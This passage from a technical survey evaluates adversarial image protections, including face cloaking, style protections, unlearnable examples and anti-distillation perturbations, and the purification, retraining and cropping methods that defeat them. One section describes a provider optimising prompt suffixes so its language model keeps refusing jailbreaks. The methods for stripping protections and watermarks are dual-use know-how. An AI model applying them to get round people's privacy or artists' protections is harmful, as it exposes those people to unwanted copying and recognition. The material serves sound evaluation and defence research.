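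The password is weak. Random passwords recovered the embedding in 1.5% of attempts for faces and 5% for paintings. Jia and colleagues consider this a slight risk, but software can guess many times. A better than even chance of success takes 14 guesses at the 5% rate and 46 at the 1.5% rate. The attacker needs the decryptor, which every permitted user must have, and some way to recognise a correct result, such as another photo of the person. Zhang and colleagues therefore class the system as a laboratory prototype with limited evidence on adaptive attacks.

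### Making a hosted model refuse forbidden requests

Customers of a hosted language model have no access to its weights, and the provider's software assembles the text that the model reads. The provider can therefore add a passage to every request to make the model more likely to refuse prohibited requests. Here the model's own operator adds the passage and decides where it goes, whereas website owners plant instructions for models that other people operate.

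A provider can write such a passage by hand or let a program search for one. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) describes a search for a short suffix s that still produces a refusal when the user tries a *jailbreak*, a rewording meant to get around the model's safety training. In simplified form, it solves

minimise over s [ maximise over A: −log p(refusal | A(x), s) ],

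where x is a forbidden request and A is a jailbreak applied to it. Each round has two steps. The program first attaches the current suffix, applies or generates jailbreaks, and selects the one that works best. It then replaces tokens in the suffix, guided by the gradient, to make the model refuse that request too. The search resembles the one in Silent Guardian, except that the program changes the provider's added text and leaves the user's text alone.

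Suppose one suffix leads to refusals in 99%, 99% and 40% of attempts with three jailbreaks, and another leads to refusals in 75% of attempts with each. The search selects the second suffix, although the first has a higher average (79%), because a user who can try all three jailbreaks against the first suffix will settle on the third.

*Defensive Prompt Patch* (2024) tests a related method on two small open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, against seven kinds of jailbreak. The added text reduced the jailbreaks' success rates to low levels and made the models only slightly less useful. Its position mattered most in an adaptive test, in which the attacker optimised a jailbreak with the defence in place. The success rate was then 42 percentage points higher when the defensive text came before the request than when it came after. Placing the text after the request also made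 the answers slightly more useful.

Both models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current hosted models, which have had different safety training. Even if the average loss of usefulness is small, some customers may lose more. For example, a nurse's questions about dangerous doses look much like forbidden requests, so text that encourages refusals will affect such questions first.

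If a model accepts images, the provider can optimise a perturbation for the same purpose and add it to every incoming image. This is technically easier than optimising text, but it helps only when a request includes an image, and the user can usually type the same request as text.

Both kinds of addition are separate from the model, so someone who has downloaded the weights can run it without the additions. So can a customer whose contract allows full control over the model's input. On an ordinary hosted service, the user cannot delete the provider's text but still writes the rest of the input, and can search for wording that counteracts that text. If the text leaks, the user can test such wording on a similar open model without the provider noticing. A company that publishes its weights therefore has to train the refusals into the model, and users can then try to remove those refusals by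 fine-tuning.

### Perturbing outputs against imitation

A competitor can copy much of what a hosted model does without obtaining its weights, by sending it many prompts and training a *student* model on the outputs. This is called *distillation*. The provider of an image generator can respond by perturbing every picture before sending it to the customer.

*Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents WaveGuard, which perturbs generated pictures to hinder such distillation. WaveGuard trains a network once to produce the perturbations, so a provider can protect pictures as fast as it generates them. The paper notes that similar work on language models adjusts answers or reasoning traces so that they still help the user but are less useful for training a student model.

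Inside the network, a *wavelet transform* separates coarse structure from fine detail. In its simplest form, it replaces two neighbouring values a and b with

low = (a + b)/√2 and high = (b − a)/√2.

The wavelet transform turns the values 100 and 120 into about 155.6 and 14.1, which are their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The first number represents the overall level and the second represents the difference, which is large at an edge. Applied along rows and columns, the transform gives one band of coarse structure and three bands of detail. WaveGuard applies it to the network's internal representation of the picture. It feeds the coarse band back into the early layers to preserve the layout, and passes the detail bands to the later layers, which generate the fine pattern of the perturbation. A final step scales the result so that no pixel changes by more than the budget.

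The training objective is an encoder attack like PhotoGuard's. The network learns to perturb a picture so that Stable Diffusion's encoder represents it like a fixed black-and-white target image, even after light compression or blurring.

To test this, Gao and colleagues built teacher models by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on four to six works by each of 28 artists. They generated pictures in each style, protected them with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and trained student models on them. The last two columns show how closely the student's style matched the teacher's, so lower values mean stronger protection. PSNR measures how closely the protected picture matches the original, so higher values are better.

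| Protection | Time per picture | PSNR | Student trained with DreamBooth | Student trained with textual inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.830 | 0.792 |
| Mist | 20.4 s | 33.1 | 0.460 | 0.440 |
| CosAttack | 17.7 s | 30.5 | 0.539 | 0.504 |
| AdvWM | 0.030 s | 34.6 | 0.628 | 0.439 |
| WaveGuard | 0.025 s | 36.2 | 0.640 | 0.500 |

WaveGuard lowered the similarity by 23% for DreamBooth and 37% for textual inversion. Mist protected better in both cases, but it would take about 236 days to protect a million pictures, compared with 7 hours for WaveGuard. AdvWM, which also uses a trained network, is nearly as fast as WaveGuard and protects slightly better, so WaveGuard's main advantage over it is better-looking pictures. Removing the wavelet part from WaveGuard weakened the protection, raising the DreamBooth student's similarity from 0.640 to 0.706, with almost the same picture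 quality.

The researchers also tried several things that a competitor might do. The unprotected figures differ slightly because they come from separate experiments.

| What the competitor does | Similarity without protection | Similarity with WaveGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a Stable Diffusion 2.1 student | 0.845 | 0.663 |
| Has 5 clean pictures among 10 | 0.844 | 0.664 |
| Has 8 clean pictures among 10 | 0.844 | 0.816 |
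| Blurs the pictures | 0.859 | 0.688 |
| Compresses them as JPEGs at quality 50 | 0.859 | 0.760 |
| Purifies them with DiffPure | 0.859 | 0.825 |

DiffPure, a 2022 method that adds noise to a picture and has a diffusion model remove it, left about 14% of the original effect. JPEG compression left 40%. A company that collects pictures on a large scale can easily automate either method. Clean pictures are harder to get if the provider protects every output, although the competitor may have collected some before the protection began.

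The experiments also test copying on a much smaller scale than the copying that worries providers. Each student learned one artist's style from a handful of pictures, whereas a competitor who wants to reproduce a commercial generator would collect far more pictures on all subjects. The competitor could also train a model with a different encoder, while both students and the surrogate belonged to the Stable Diffusion family.

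A provider can change the perturbation for all future outputs whenever a countermeasure appears, which is an advantage over an artist whose work is already online. But it usually cannot tell a competitor's account from any other, so it perturbs every customer's pictures. WaveGuard targets an encoder that open editors also use, so if a designer pays for a picture and then tries to edit it in Stable Diffusion, the edit may go wrong.

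## Testing against retraining, new fine-tuning methods and later models

Someone who posts a picture cannot change its perturbation later, so she needs to know beforehand how it will hold up against training methods and models that she did not choose. A fair test has five steps:

1. Pick a training method that the protection's makers did not supply, such as a popular public script, and adjust it on clean pictures until it copies them well.
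2. Train one model on the clean pictures and another on the protected versions, with the same settings.
3. Generate pictures from both models with the same prompts, and ask people to compare them without telling them which model made which. For a face recogniser, count the errors on new, unprotected photos instead.
4. Repeat the test with a newer model, preferably one whose encoder differs from the surrogate's.
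5. Repeat it with some clean pictures among the protected ones.

The clean model is necessary because a training script that copies even clean pictures badly will make any protection look effective. Using the same training setup for all protections also makes their results comparable, and *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) describes a shared pipeline for DreamBooth. The last step can completely change how effective a protection appears. Anti-DreamBooth lost almost all its effect when three of four photos were clean, while WaveGuard kept most of its effect when five of ten were clean.

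### How Fawkes and LowKey cloak a face

Large face recognition systems usually use a *feature extractor*, a network that turns a face into a list of numbers. The operator stores these numbers for a *gallery* of photos of known people. To identify someone in a new photo, the system finds the gallery photo whose numbers are closest to those of the new one.

Suppose the extractor describes each face with only two numbers. Ordinary photos of Alice lie near (0, 0), and photos of Beth lie near (2, 1). If cloaking moves all of Alice's gallery photos to about (5, 5), a street-camera picture of Alice at (0, 0) is closer to Beth's photos than to Alice's cloaked ones, so the system misidentifies her as Beth. But if the gallery also holds one uncloaked photo of Alice, that photo is the closest match and the system identifies her correctly, so a single unprotected photo can undo the protection.

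Shan and colleagues designed Fawkes to move a photo towards a different person. The program picks a photo x_T of someone whose features are very unlike the user's, and solves

minimise the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(x_T), with the visible change kept below a limit,

where Φ is the feature extractor. The other person doesn't have to be in the operator's gallery. Fawkes computes a separate cloak for every photo, which makes the cloaks harder to detect and remove. In the original tests, it prevented recognition at least 95% of the time, and always succeeded against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

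Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, questioned these results. The tests on commercial services had used a gallery of only 50 pictures, and Fawkes assumed that operators train a model on each person's photos, whereas most compare photos using a ready-made extractor. Their own tool, LowKey, pushes a photo away from its original features without aiming at another person. In simplified form, it solves

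maximise the average over i of [‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x̃)‖² + ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(G(x̃))‖²] − α · LPIPS(x, x̃).

x̃ is the cloaked photo, the fᵢ are four surrogate extractors, and G blurs the photo slightly so that the cloak also works after smoothing. The last term penalises visible changes. Before each calculation, the program finds, crops and aligns the face, as a real recognition system would.

Cherepanova and colleagues tested both tools on photos of 530 celebrities, cloaking the gallery photos of 100 of them. The table shows how often two commercial services still recognised these 100 people in new photos.

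| Gallery photos | Amazon, best match | Amazon, among the 50 best matches | Microsoft, best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cloaked | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Cloaked with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The middle column matters for police searches, where an officer may look through a list of candidates. By that measure, Fawkes gave almost no protection, while LowKey gave almost perfect protection against both services as they were in early 2021.

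### Retraining the recogniser or waiting for a better one

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then tested what an operator could do with photos it had already collected. They used photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, one person had cloaked all their own gallery photos and the other 529 had cloaked none. They averaged the error rate over 20 such people.

The retraining that made the cloaks useless took 500 steps of fine-tuning on original and cloaked photos of 265 other celebrities. This is easier than making a recogniser robust in general, because the operator only has to handle perturbations that can no longer change. A tool might prevent such training by cloaking each user's photos in a different, secret way. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues regard designing such a tool as an open problem, and it would not help against an operator who waits for a better recogniser.

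Waiting for later models required no knowledge of the protection tools. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, fooled only the extractor it used as its surrogate. Version 1.0, from April 2021, fooled its own surrogate every time and transferred to several older extractors, but failed against MagFace, released a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a recogniser that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey.

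The CLIP result is less clear-cut than the MagFace result. Ordinary fine-tuning on faces made CLIP accurate but removed most of its resistance to LowKey. The researchers restored the resistance by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. The averaged model misidentified 16% of the photos of LowKey users, about twice its error rate on unprotected people. An operator who adopted the newest model without averaging the weights might therefore have got a recogniser that LowKey still fooled.

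Operators might also hesitate to switch to a robust recogniser that is slightly less accurate for people who don't perturb their photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss by running MagFace first and using the robust recogniser only when MagFace's prediction had low confidence.

To measure the effect of time over a longer period, they switched from faces to ordinary objects. They computed perturbations with a budget of 16/255 on four image classifiers from 2015 or earlier, then tested them on later classifiers.

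| Classifier | Published | Correct on clean pictures | Correct on perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The paper exaggerates in calling the perturbations almost ineffective on later models. They still lowered the 2020 model's score by 26 percentage points, and one 2019 model did much worse than a 2018 one. But a protector needs the perturbation to work on every later model that an operator might try, so the most resistant one matters most.

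An updated tool doesn't help people who used the old one, and about 500,000 people had downloaded the original version of Fawkes. When half of a person's photos carried the original cloak and half carried the version 1.0 cloak, the extractor that version 1.0 normally fools every time made errors on only 6% of new photos. The original cloaks didn't work against this extractor, so the photos carrying them served as clean ones.

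The experiments used photos from a curated collection that were already cropped and aligned, which made recognition easier than in real surveillance. But they also counted a search as failed if the right person came second, which favoured the protector. Neither point affects the argument about which side acts last.

### Three style protections under an ordinary script

Hönig and colleagues made the same argument for art and tested it with human judges. They chose five historical artists, such as Edvard Munch, and five living ones, and protected 18 pictures by each artist with Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They set Glaze to its highest intensity and used a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the other two. They then used a public script to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the pictures, and generated images for ten prompts, such as "a shoe" and "a village in a thunderstorm".

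The judges, paid online workers, saw pairs of pictures in random order. One picture in each pair came from a model trained on protected art, and the other from a model trained on the unprotected originals. Five people judged each pair for quality and five for how well it matched the artist's style. For each artist and question,

success rate = votes for the imitation made from protected art / (10 prompts × 5 judges).

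A rate of 50% means the judges have no preference, so the protection has made no difference, while a rate near 0% means it has spoiled nearly every imitation. The table gives the average rates for quality and style.

| What the forger does first | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.6% / 21.8% | 22.2% / 30.8% | 9.0% / 19.4% |
| Adds random noise | 20.6% / 31.2% | 29.6% / 35.4% | 21.0% / 35.4% |
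| Uses noisy upscaling | 45.0% / 44.0% | 39.4% / 41.6% | 42.8% / 44.2% |
| Tries four methods and keeps the best result | 56.6% / 52.4% | 56.6% / 51.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% |

The first row contains the most surprising result for Glaze. Hönig and colleagues report that judges comparing style preferred 30% of the imitations made from protected art to those made from unprotected art, even though the forger had not tried to bypass the protection. The rate for quality was lower. Glaze's own evaluation implies a rate of at most 10%, because a judge would prefer the imitation from protected art only if it had succeeded or the other had failed. In that evaluation, about 6% of imitations from protected art succeeded and about 4% of those from unprotected art failed.

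Much of the gap probably comes from the training script. Glaze's makers had sent Hönig and colleagues their own script, which used Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of the version 2.1 named in the Glaze paper. It produced much worse imitations, even from unprotected art. The studies also evaluated imitations differently. Glaze's makers asked artists whether a set of imitations was successful, while Hönig and colleagues asked lay people which of two pictures was better.

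*Noisy upscaling*, which adds random noise to a picture and then runs Stable Diffusion's upscaler on it, raised the median rate across artists above 40% for all three tools. Adding noise alone leaves the perturbation in the picture, and the upscaler alone largely preserves it. But the upscaler was trained on pictures with added noise and has a setting for the amount of noise in its input. When this is set high, the upscaler redraws the fine detail and removes the perturbation along with the noise. The forger doesn't need access to the weights of the model that will learn the style, so the method also works with a commercial fine-tuning service.

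For the last row of the table, the researchers used the judges' own votes to pick the best of four attempts, then compared it with a single attempt from unprotected art. Even four equally good methods would exceed 50% on average under that rule, so the row does not mean that protected art is easier to copy than unprotected art. However, a real forger can make several attempts and keep the best.

Protection varied widely between artists. With Glaze and noisy upscaling, the average of the two rates ranged from 21% for one living artist to 56% for another. The model imitated the first artist poorly even from unprotected pictures, so a low rate may not mean that Glaze worked well. Fame made little difference: the average was 42.2% for the historical artists and 43.5% for the living ones. Glaze's makers had criticised an earlier purification method for working only on famous artists, and this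 result shows that noisy upscaling does not have that weakness.

The study included only ten artists, too few to explain the variation, and each artist's rate for one question is based on only 50 votes. Most artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses, so lay people judged style instead. They may miss differences that an artist would notice, although an artist's customers are often lay people too. The study also used an older model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, which dates from 2022.

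A later comparison supports the main result with different methods. In November 2026, Park and colleagues applied noisy upscaling to photos of ten people and works by ten artists. The face score, which is lower when protection is stronger, was 0.408 for unprotected photos and between 0.404 and 0.413 for the six protections tested. For art, the score was 0.402 without protection and between 0.390 and 0.405 with it. Their own method, PDM, had by far the strongest effect on protected files that had not been upscaled, but did no better than the others after upscaling. The scores are automatic, and the comparison did not include Glaze.

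### The Glaze team's answer

Glaze 2.0 and a second version of Mist came out after the judges had finished. Hönig and colleagues tried both on pictures by the living artist Stas Voloshin. The perturbations were more visible than before, but noisy upscaling still gave almost perfect imitations. This was a visual check on one artist, whose smooth, cartoon-like style is an easy case for the upscaler.

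In a public reply, the Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. The team objected that the upscaler replaces many of the picture's pixels with generated ones, so the more of the perturbation it removes, the more it also removes of the artist's detail, which the forger wants. Faces, textured art and high-contrast pictures lose the most, while flat colours and smooth surfaces change little. The team first tested this with its own version of the upscaler, and later acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better pictures. The human ratings also weaken the objection, since judges would not have chosen the resulting imitations more than 40% of the time if upscaling usually ruined the style.

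The two groups' deeper disagreement is about whether an imperfect tool is worth having. Hönig and colleagues argue that false confidence can lead artists to publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze team compares its tool to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and expects artists to re-protect their pictures after each update. The comparison holds only for forgers who download the pictures after they are re-protected, because an update doesn't change copies that have already been saved.

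The Glaze team added what it calls short-term tweaks against noisy upscaling to Glaze 2.1. Hönig and colleagues accept that this version protects against the specific methods they used, but they report no test of it. The team's sample pictures of detailed photographs, textured art and smoother art suggest an improvement, but without success rates or independent judges they don't show how large it is. The team says that the upscaler still has a stronger effect on pictures with smooth surfaces and clear colours, especially in styles that the base model already reproduces well, such as anime.

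The Glaze team now offers version 2.2 on the project's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, and the only change listed there is support for newer graphics cards. The team also says on its website that Glaze is not a permanent solution and that a future algorithm could make protected art vulnerable again.

### Adversarial training against unlearnable examples

For classifiers, the standard answer to unlearnable examples is adversarial training. Instead of training on each protected picture x̃ as it is, the unauthorised user looks for the small further change η that makes it hardest to classify, and trains on that version:

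minimise over θ the average of [ maximise over η: L(f(x̃ + η), y) ], with every value of η between −ρ and ρ.

As before, f is the classifier with weights θ, L is its loss and y is the correct label. The user chooses the training budget ρ.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved why adversarial training works against these perturbations. Suppose the protector changed a pixel from 100 to 108 and the user trains with a budget of 8. The training then covers every value from 100 to 116, including the original 100. In general, if the user's budget ρ is at least as large as the protector's, the original picture is among the versions that the inner search considers. The loss on the hardest version is therefore at least as high as the loss on the original. The user can limit the loss on the original, without ever seeing it, by reducing the loss on the hardest version.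 In tests against six kinds of perturbation, adversarial training recovered most of the lost accuracy.

With a budget of 4, the training would cover only 104 to 112 and the guarantee would no longer apply. Some protectors exploit this. According to *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026), the methods REM and SEM were designed to survive adversarial training, but they work only while the user's budget is less than half of the protector's. A user can try larger budgets, but the protector cannot increase hers much without making the perturbation visible. The same paper introduces MI-UE, which held a classifier to 45.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in one adversarial training setting, much lower than the 79% that Huang and colleagues measured for their original method. Adversarial training therefore does not always restore a useful model.

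*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that a model adversarially trained on its protected examples reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% below training on the originals, and concludes that the model is largely unusable. But adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat even on clean pictures, so a fair comparison would use it on both the originals and the protected examples to separate that loss from the effect of the protection.

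Many users can more easily start from a pretrained model. Unlearnable examples give a network a shortcut, but a pretrained network already has useful features and needs the shortcut less. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) examined the common practice of freezing a pretrained model's early layers and fine-tuning the rest. The frozen layers responded mainly to the broad shapes and gradual changes in natural images and filtered out most of the perturbation, which consisted of finer patterns. Fine-tuning this way therefore weakens the protection even when the user doesn't intend it to.

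*When Priors Backfire* (2026) proposes BAIT, which ties the perturbations to chosen wrong labels so strongly that even a pretrained classifier relies on them. The perturbations were computed on one pretrained network and tested on networks pretrained on other datasets. These were small classifiers, so the results are weak evidence of how BAIT would affect the large generators that people use to copy faces and styles.

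### Later open generators

Park and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning test on two later generators. They computed each protection on Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained all three generators on the same protected photos of ten people. Lower face scores mean stronger protection.

| Protection | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.454 | 0.662 |
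| PhotoGuard | 0.172 | 0.191 | 0.687 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.338 | 0.693 |
| AdvDM | 0.343 | 0.367 | 0.696 |
| PDM | 0.070 | 0.076 | 0.461 |

Nearly all the protection carried over to version 2.1, which uses the same encoder as 1.5. SDXL has a different encoder, text components and denoiser, and all five older methods in the test failed on it completely. PDM still lowered the score by 30%. But SDXL makes better copies in general, so a person protected with PDM was easier to copy with SDXL than an unprotected person was with version 1.5.

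SDXL dates from 2023, and many newer open generators use a transformer as the denoiser. There is little evidence on how well protections work against these newer models. *VOID* (2026) computes its protection on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tests it on several other models, including LCM, a distilled model that generates pictures in very few steps. After fine-tuning on pictures protected by VOID, LCM produced images with an FID of 455.36, compared with 139.47 for the older method ACE, where higher values mean more disruption. VOID also caused colour shifts and distorted content in the transformer models FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein, but those tests involved editing a protected picture rather than training on it. Park and colleagues suggest computing protections on several different generators at once, but say it is still unknown whether such protections would transfer to newer designs.

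### Checking a single picture before release

These averages can mislead an artist about how well her own work is protected. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected*, measured how protection varied across 300 artworks, using six protections at nine strengths. They trained a separate model on each picture and scored the protection from 0 to 1. A score of 0 meant that the model copied the style as well as one trained on the clean original, and 1 meant that it learned nothing about the style from training.

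The same protection at the same strength gave very different scores from one artwork to another. These differences were larger than those between repeated training runs, and they remained when the researchers switched to another model or retrained the whole denoiser. An artwork that was hard to protect with one method was usually hard to protect with the others.

Kang and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate how well a perturbation protects an artwork without running the full training test. It uses measurements of the artwork, the perturbation and existing models' responses to the protected file. One measurement comes from adding noise to the picture and having a generator restore it, which previews what fine-tuning would learn. The check takes about 12% as much computation as a training run. In 12.8% of cases it wrongly predicted that a picture would reach a chosen level of protection,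 compared with 9.5% for an actual training run and 19.2% for relying on the protection method's average.

Their tool, PATINA, uses such predictions to choose a method and strength for each picture. It was tested at a modest level of protection, which allowed about half of the generated pictures to remain usable and in the artist's style. With PATINA, 3.8% of artworks fell short of this level, compared with 17.8% when every picture received the same treatment at the same average visibility. Among the hardest quarter of the artworks, the share fell from 48.4% to 3.0%. At a stricter level, which allowed about a fifth of the generated pictures to remain usable and in the artist's style, 22.8% of artworks still fell short.

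These figures assume that the forger trains on the protected file as it is. If the forger uses strong purification, few artworks reach the chosen level of protection with any method, and PATINA can only warn the artist which ones will not. The predictor also needs trial runs on each new generator to adjust its estimates, so it cannot estimate a picture's protection against future generators.

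## Testing against input filtering

Input filtering, also called purification, can take an unauthorised user a minute, while retraining takes hours. Filtering is as useful for editing one portrait as for training on fifty.

### Why purification works

The two-pixel picture from the PhotoGuard example shows how filtering can remove protection. The protector changed the pixels from (100, 120) to (108, 112), which moved the encoder's output, E = 3a − 2b, from 60 to 100. If a user blurs the protected picture by replacing both pixels with their average, the result is (110, 110), the same as blurring the original. The editor then receives the same input whether or not the picture was protected.

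The blur also removes the original contrast between the two pixels. Simple filters always remove some fine detail along with the perturbation, because they cannot distinguish the two.

A protector could instead brighten both pixels by 8. Blurring would give (118, 118), so this perturbation survives, but it moves E by only 8, compared with 40 for the one that blurring erases. An optimisation that maximises only the change in E therefore produces the fragile perturbation. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency in real protections, which add many more fine, rapidly alternating patterns than natural pictures contain.

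A generative model trained on clean pictures has learned which details usually go with which shapes. When it purifies a protected portrait, it redraws the skin as skin normally looks, without the perturbation. The model needs no information about how the protection works, or even whether the picture is protected.

### Compression, blurring and cropping

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most heavily for the fine ones. For example, if JPEG rounds to multiples of 10, a strength of 42 becomes 40. A perturbation that raises the strength to 44 is lost, because 44 also rounds to 40, but one that raises it to 46 survives, because 46 rounds to 50.

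Zhao and colleagues measured how much compression weakens protection against copying a style with textual inversion. They protected works by three artists with a perturbation budget of 8/255. A classifier recognised the artist's style in 99.7% of pictures generated from unprotected art and in 0.7% of those generated from art protected with Mist. Compressing the protected files before training raised the figure from 0.7% to 90.3% for Mist, from 12.3% to 92.3% for PhotoGuard, and from 9.0% to 66.0% for AdvDM. Someone who saves the files as JPEGs before training may therefore remove most of the protection without intending to.

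Other simple steps can weaken a protection just as much. UnGANable, from 2023, protects photos against face editors that first convert a photo into a numerical code. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues report in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* that such an editor recognisably reproduced 63% of the protected faces after a slight blur, and none without it.

VINE adds a watermark to a picture to prove its origin. The watermark uses coarse patterns to survive editing, but these turned out to be concentrated along the picture's edges. In a test, cropping away 0.7% of the picture and enlarging the rest reduced the detection rate from 100% to 6.6%. A protective perturbation could have the same weakness, so tests should include a small crop even if the protection survives compression.

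### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, which already appeared in the WaveGuard tests, adds noise to the picture and then has a diffusion model remove it. Hönig and colleagues give the formula for the noisy picture:

x_t = √α · x̃ + √(1 − α) · η,

where x̃ is the protected picture, η is random noise, and α sets how much of the picture remains. With α = 0.96 and pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, the picture keeps 98% of its contrast and gains noise with a standard deviation of about 25 brightness levels. A perturbation of at most 16 levels is hard to make out in this noise, but the outlines of a face are still visible. The diffusion model then fills in details that suit those outlines. More noise removes more of the perturbation, but also leaves the model to invent more of the picture.

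GridPure adapts this method to larger pictures. It cuts the picture into overlapping tiles, adds a little noise to each, removes it, and merges the tiles. It repeats this many times, which preserves the picture better than a single pass with heavy noise. Zhao and colleagues measured a running time of about three minutes per picture on one graphics card.

### Purifiers built for these protections

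IMPRESS uses the encoder's mistake as a clue. If a latent diffusion model encodes a clean picture and decodes the result, almost the same picture comes back. With a protected picture, the encoder's output is wrong, so the decoded picture looks different. IMPRESS therefore searches for a picture that survives the round trip. In simplified form, it solves

minimise ‖x′ − Dec(E(x′))‖² + w · (visible difference between x′ and x̃),

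where x′ is the purified picture, E is the encoder, Dec is the decoder, and w sets the balance between the two terms.

Glaze's developers criticised the purification method IMPRESS in 2023 for working only on famous artists. A base model that can already imitate Van Gogh needs to learn little from the images used to fine-tune it, so a good imitation of Van Gogh doesn't show that IMPRESS removed the protective perturbations. A fair test uses artists whom the model imitates badly before fine-tuning.

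LightShed trains a network to find the perturbation in a protected picture, then subtracts what the network finds. It trains on pairs of clean and protected pictures, which anyone can make with a public protection tool. In the two-pixel example, a perfect network would find (+8, −8), and subtracting that from (108, 112) would restore the original (100, 120), including the contrast that a blur destroys. But the network learns one tool's patterns, so an update to the tool may require new training.

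### How much protection remains

Zhao and colleagues compared several purifiers on the same task. They took the pictures, masks and prompts from the DiffusionGuard tests, computed six protections on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 16/255, purified the protected pictures, and ran 2,100 inpainting edits. They compared each result with the same edit of the clean original.

One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as two pictures become more alike:

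PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / e).

Here e is the typical difference between corresponding pixel values (the square root of the mean squared difference). An e of 40 brightness levels gives a PSNR of about 16 decibels (dB), and an e of 20 gives about 22 dB. A 6 dB gain therefore means that e has halved, and a 3 dB gain means that it has fallen by about 30%.

PSNR compares pictures one pair at a time, while FID compares two whole sets. A network describes each picture as a list of numbers, and FID measures how far the two sets differ in the averages of these numbers and in how they vary. With a single number per picture, the formula would be

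FID = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

If one set had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the other had 8 and 3, the FID would be 9 + 1 = 10. FID compares sets, so it cannot show whether a particular edit kept the right person's face.

The table gives the FID for edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Lower values mean the edits were closer to edits of the clean originals, so less protection remained. SDS is a faster variant of the diffusion attack.

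| Protection | Not purified | JPEG | IMPRESS | GridPure | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 60.4 | 49.8 | 69.2 | 41.9 | 24.5 |
| AdvPaint | 78.8 | 37.6 | 89.4 | 36.4 | 21.1 |
| DiffusionGuard | 53.5 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 37.4 | 19.9 |
| Mist | 71.8 | 47.2 | 94.2 | 38.4 | 29.9 |
| PhotoGuard | 69.9 | 47.4 | 82.3 | 38.7 | 33.9 |
| SDS | 42.6 | 38.9 | 52.2 | 34.1 | 22.2 |
| None | – | 14.4 | 16.9 | 38.3 | 19.3 |

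EditorClean, the researchers' own purifier, reduced the FID by roughly 50% to 70% and raised the PSNR by about 3 to 6 dB. For AdvPaint, the PSNR rose from 13.83 to 19.35 dB, meaning the typical difference fell from about 52 brightness levels to 27.

Purifying an unprotected photo also changes later edits, so the table's results for protected photos need to be compared with those for purified unprotected photos. GridPure gave an FID of 38.3 for unprotected photos and between 34.1 and 41.9 for protected ones. It therefore removed nearly all of the measurable protection, and most of the remaining difference is damage from GridPure itself. EditorClean preserved the photo better but left some of the effect of PhotoGuard and Mist. Adding more noise before cleaning lowered the FID for both to about 26.

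Edits were worse after purification with IMPRESS than without any purification for five of the six protections. This fits the doubts of Glaze's makers, although the test did not include Glaze.

Purification also restored fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues trained DreamBooth on 19 subjects and measured the share of generated pictures that showed the right kind of subject. It was 59.2% with clean training pictures, 34.7% with pictures protected by Mist and 23.7% with pictures protected by PhotoGuard. After purification with EditorClean, it was 61.3% for both protections.

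### Why a mismatch between models can erase a protection

If a perturbation fails to transfer to an image generator, the photo loses its protection altogether, because the generator redraws it as a new file without the perturbation. The new file no longer disrupts even the surrogate, the model used to compute the perturbation. When a perturbation fails to transfer between classifiers, the second classifier labels the photo correctly, but the file is unchanged and still fools the first.

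Filtering can weaken protection even when the filter's encoder differs only slightly from the one the protection targets. Zhao and colleagues retrained only Stable Diffusion's encoder for about an hour so that it represented noisy pictures like clean ones. Passing protected photos through this encoder and the original decoder lowered PhotoGuard's FID from 69.9 to 33.7, about as much as EditorClean did.

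A newer surrogate does not solve the problem. The researchers also computed PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist on Step1X-Edit, a transformer-based editor, and these protections disrupted its edits. EditorClean, which is built on another transformer model, FLUX.1, still lowered the FID from 118–126 to 52–57. The two models have similar designs but different weights, and a perturbation computed for one transferred poorly to the other.

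### Asking an ordinary image model to remove the noise

Pleimling and colleagues showed in February 2026 that ordinary image-to-image models can purify protected pictures when given prompts such as "Denoise the image", so a user doesn't need a purpose-built purifier. They tested four open models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.1, and the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

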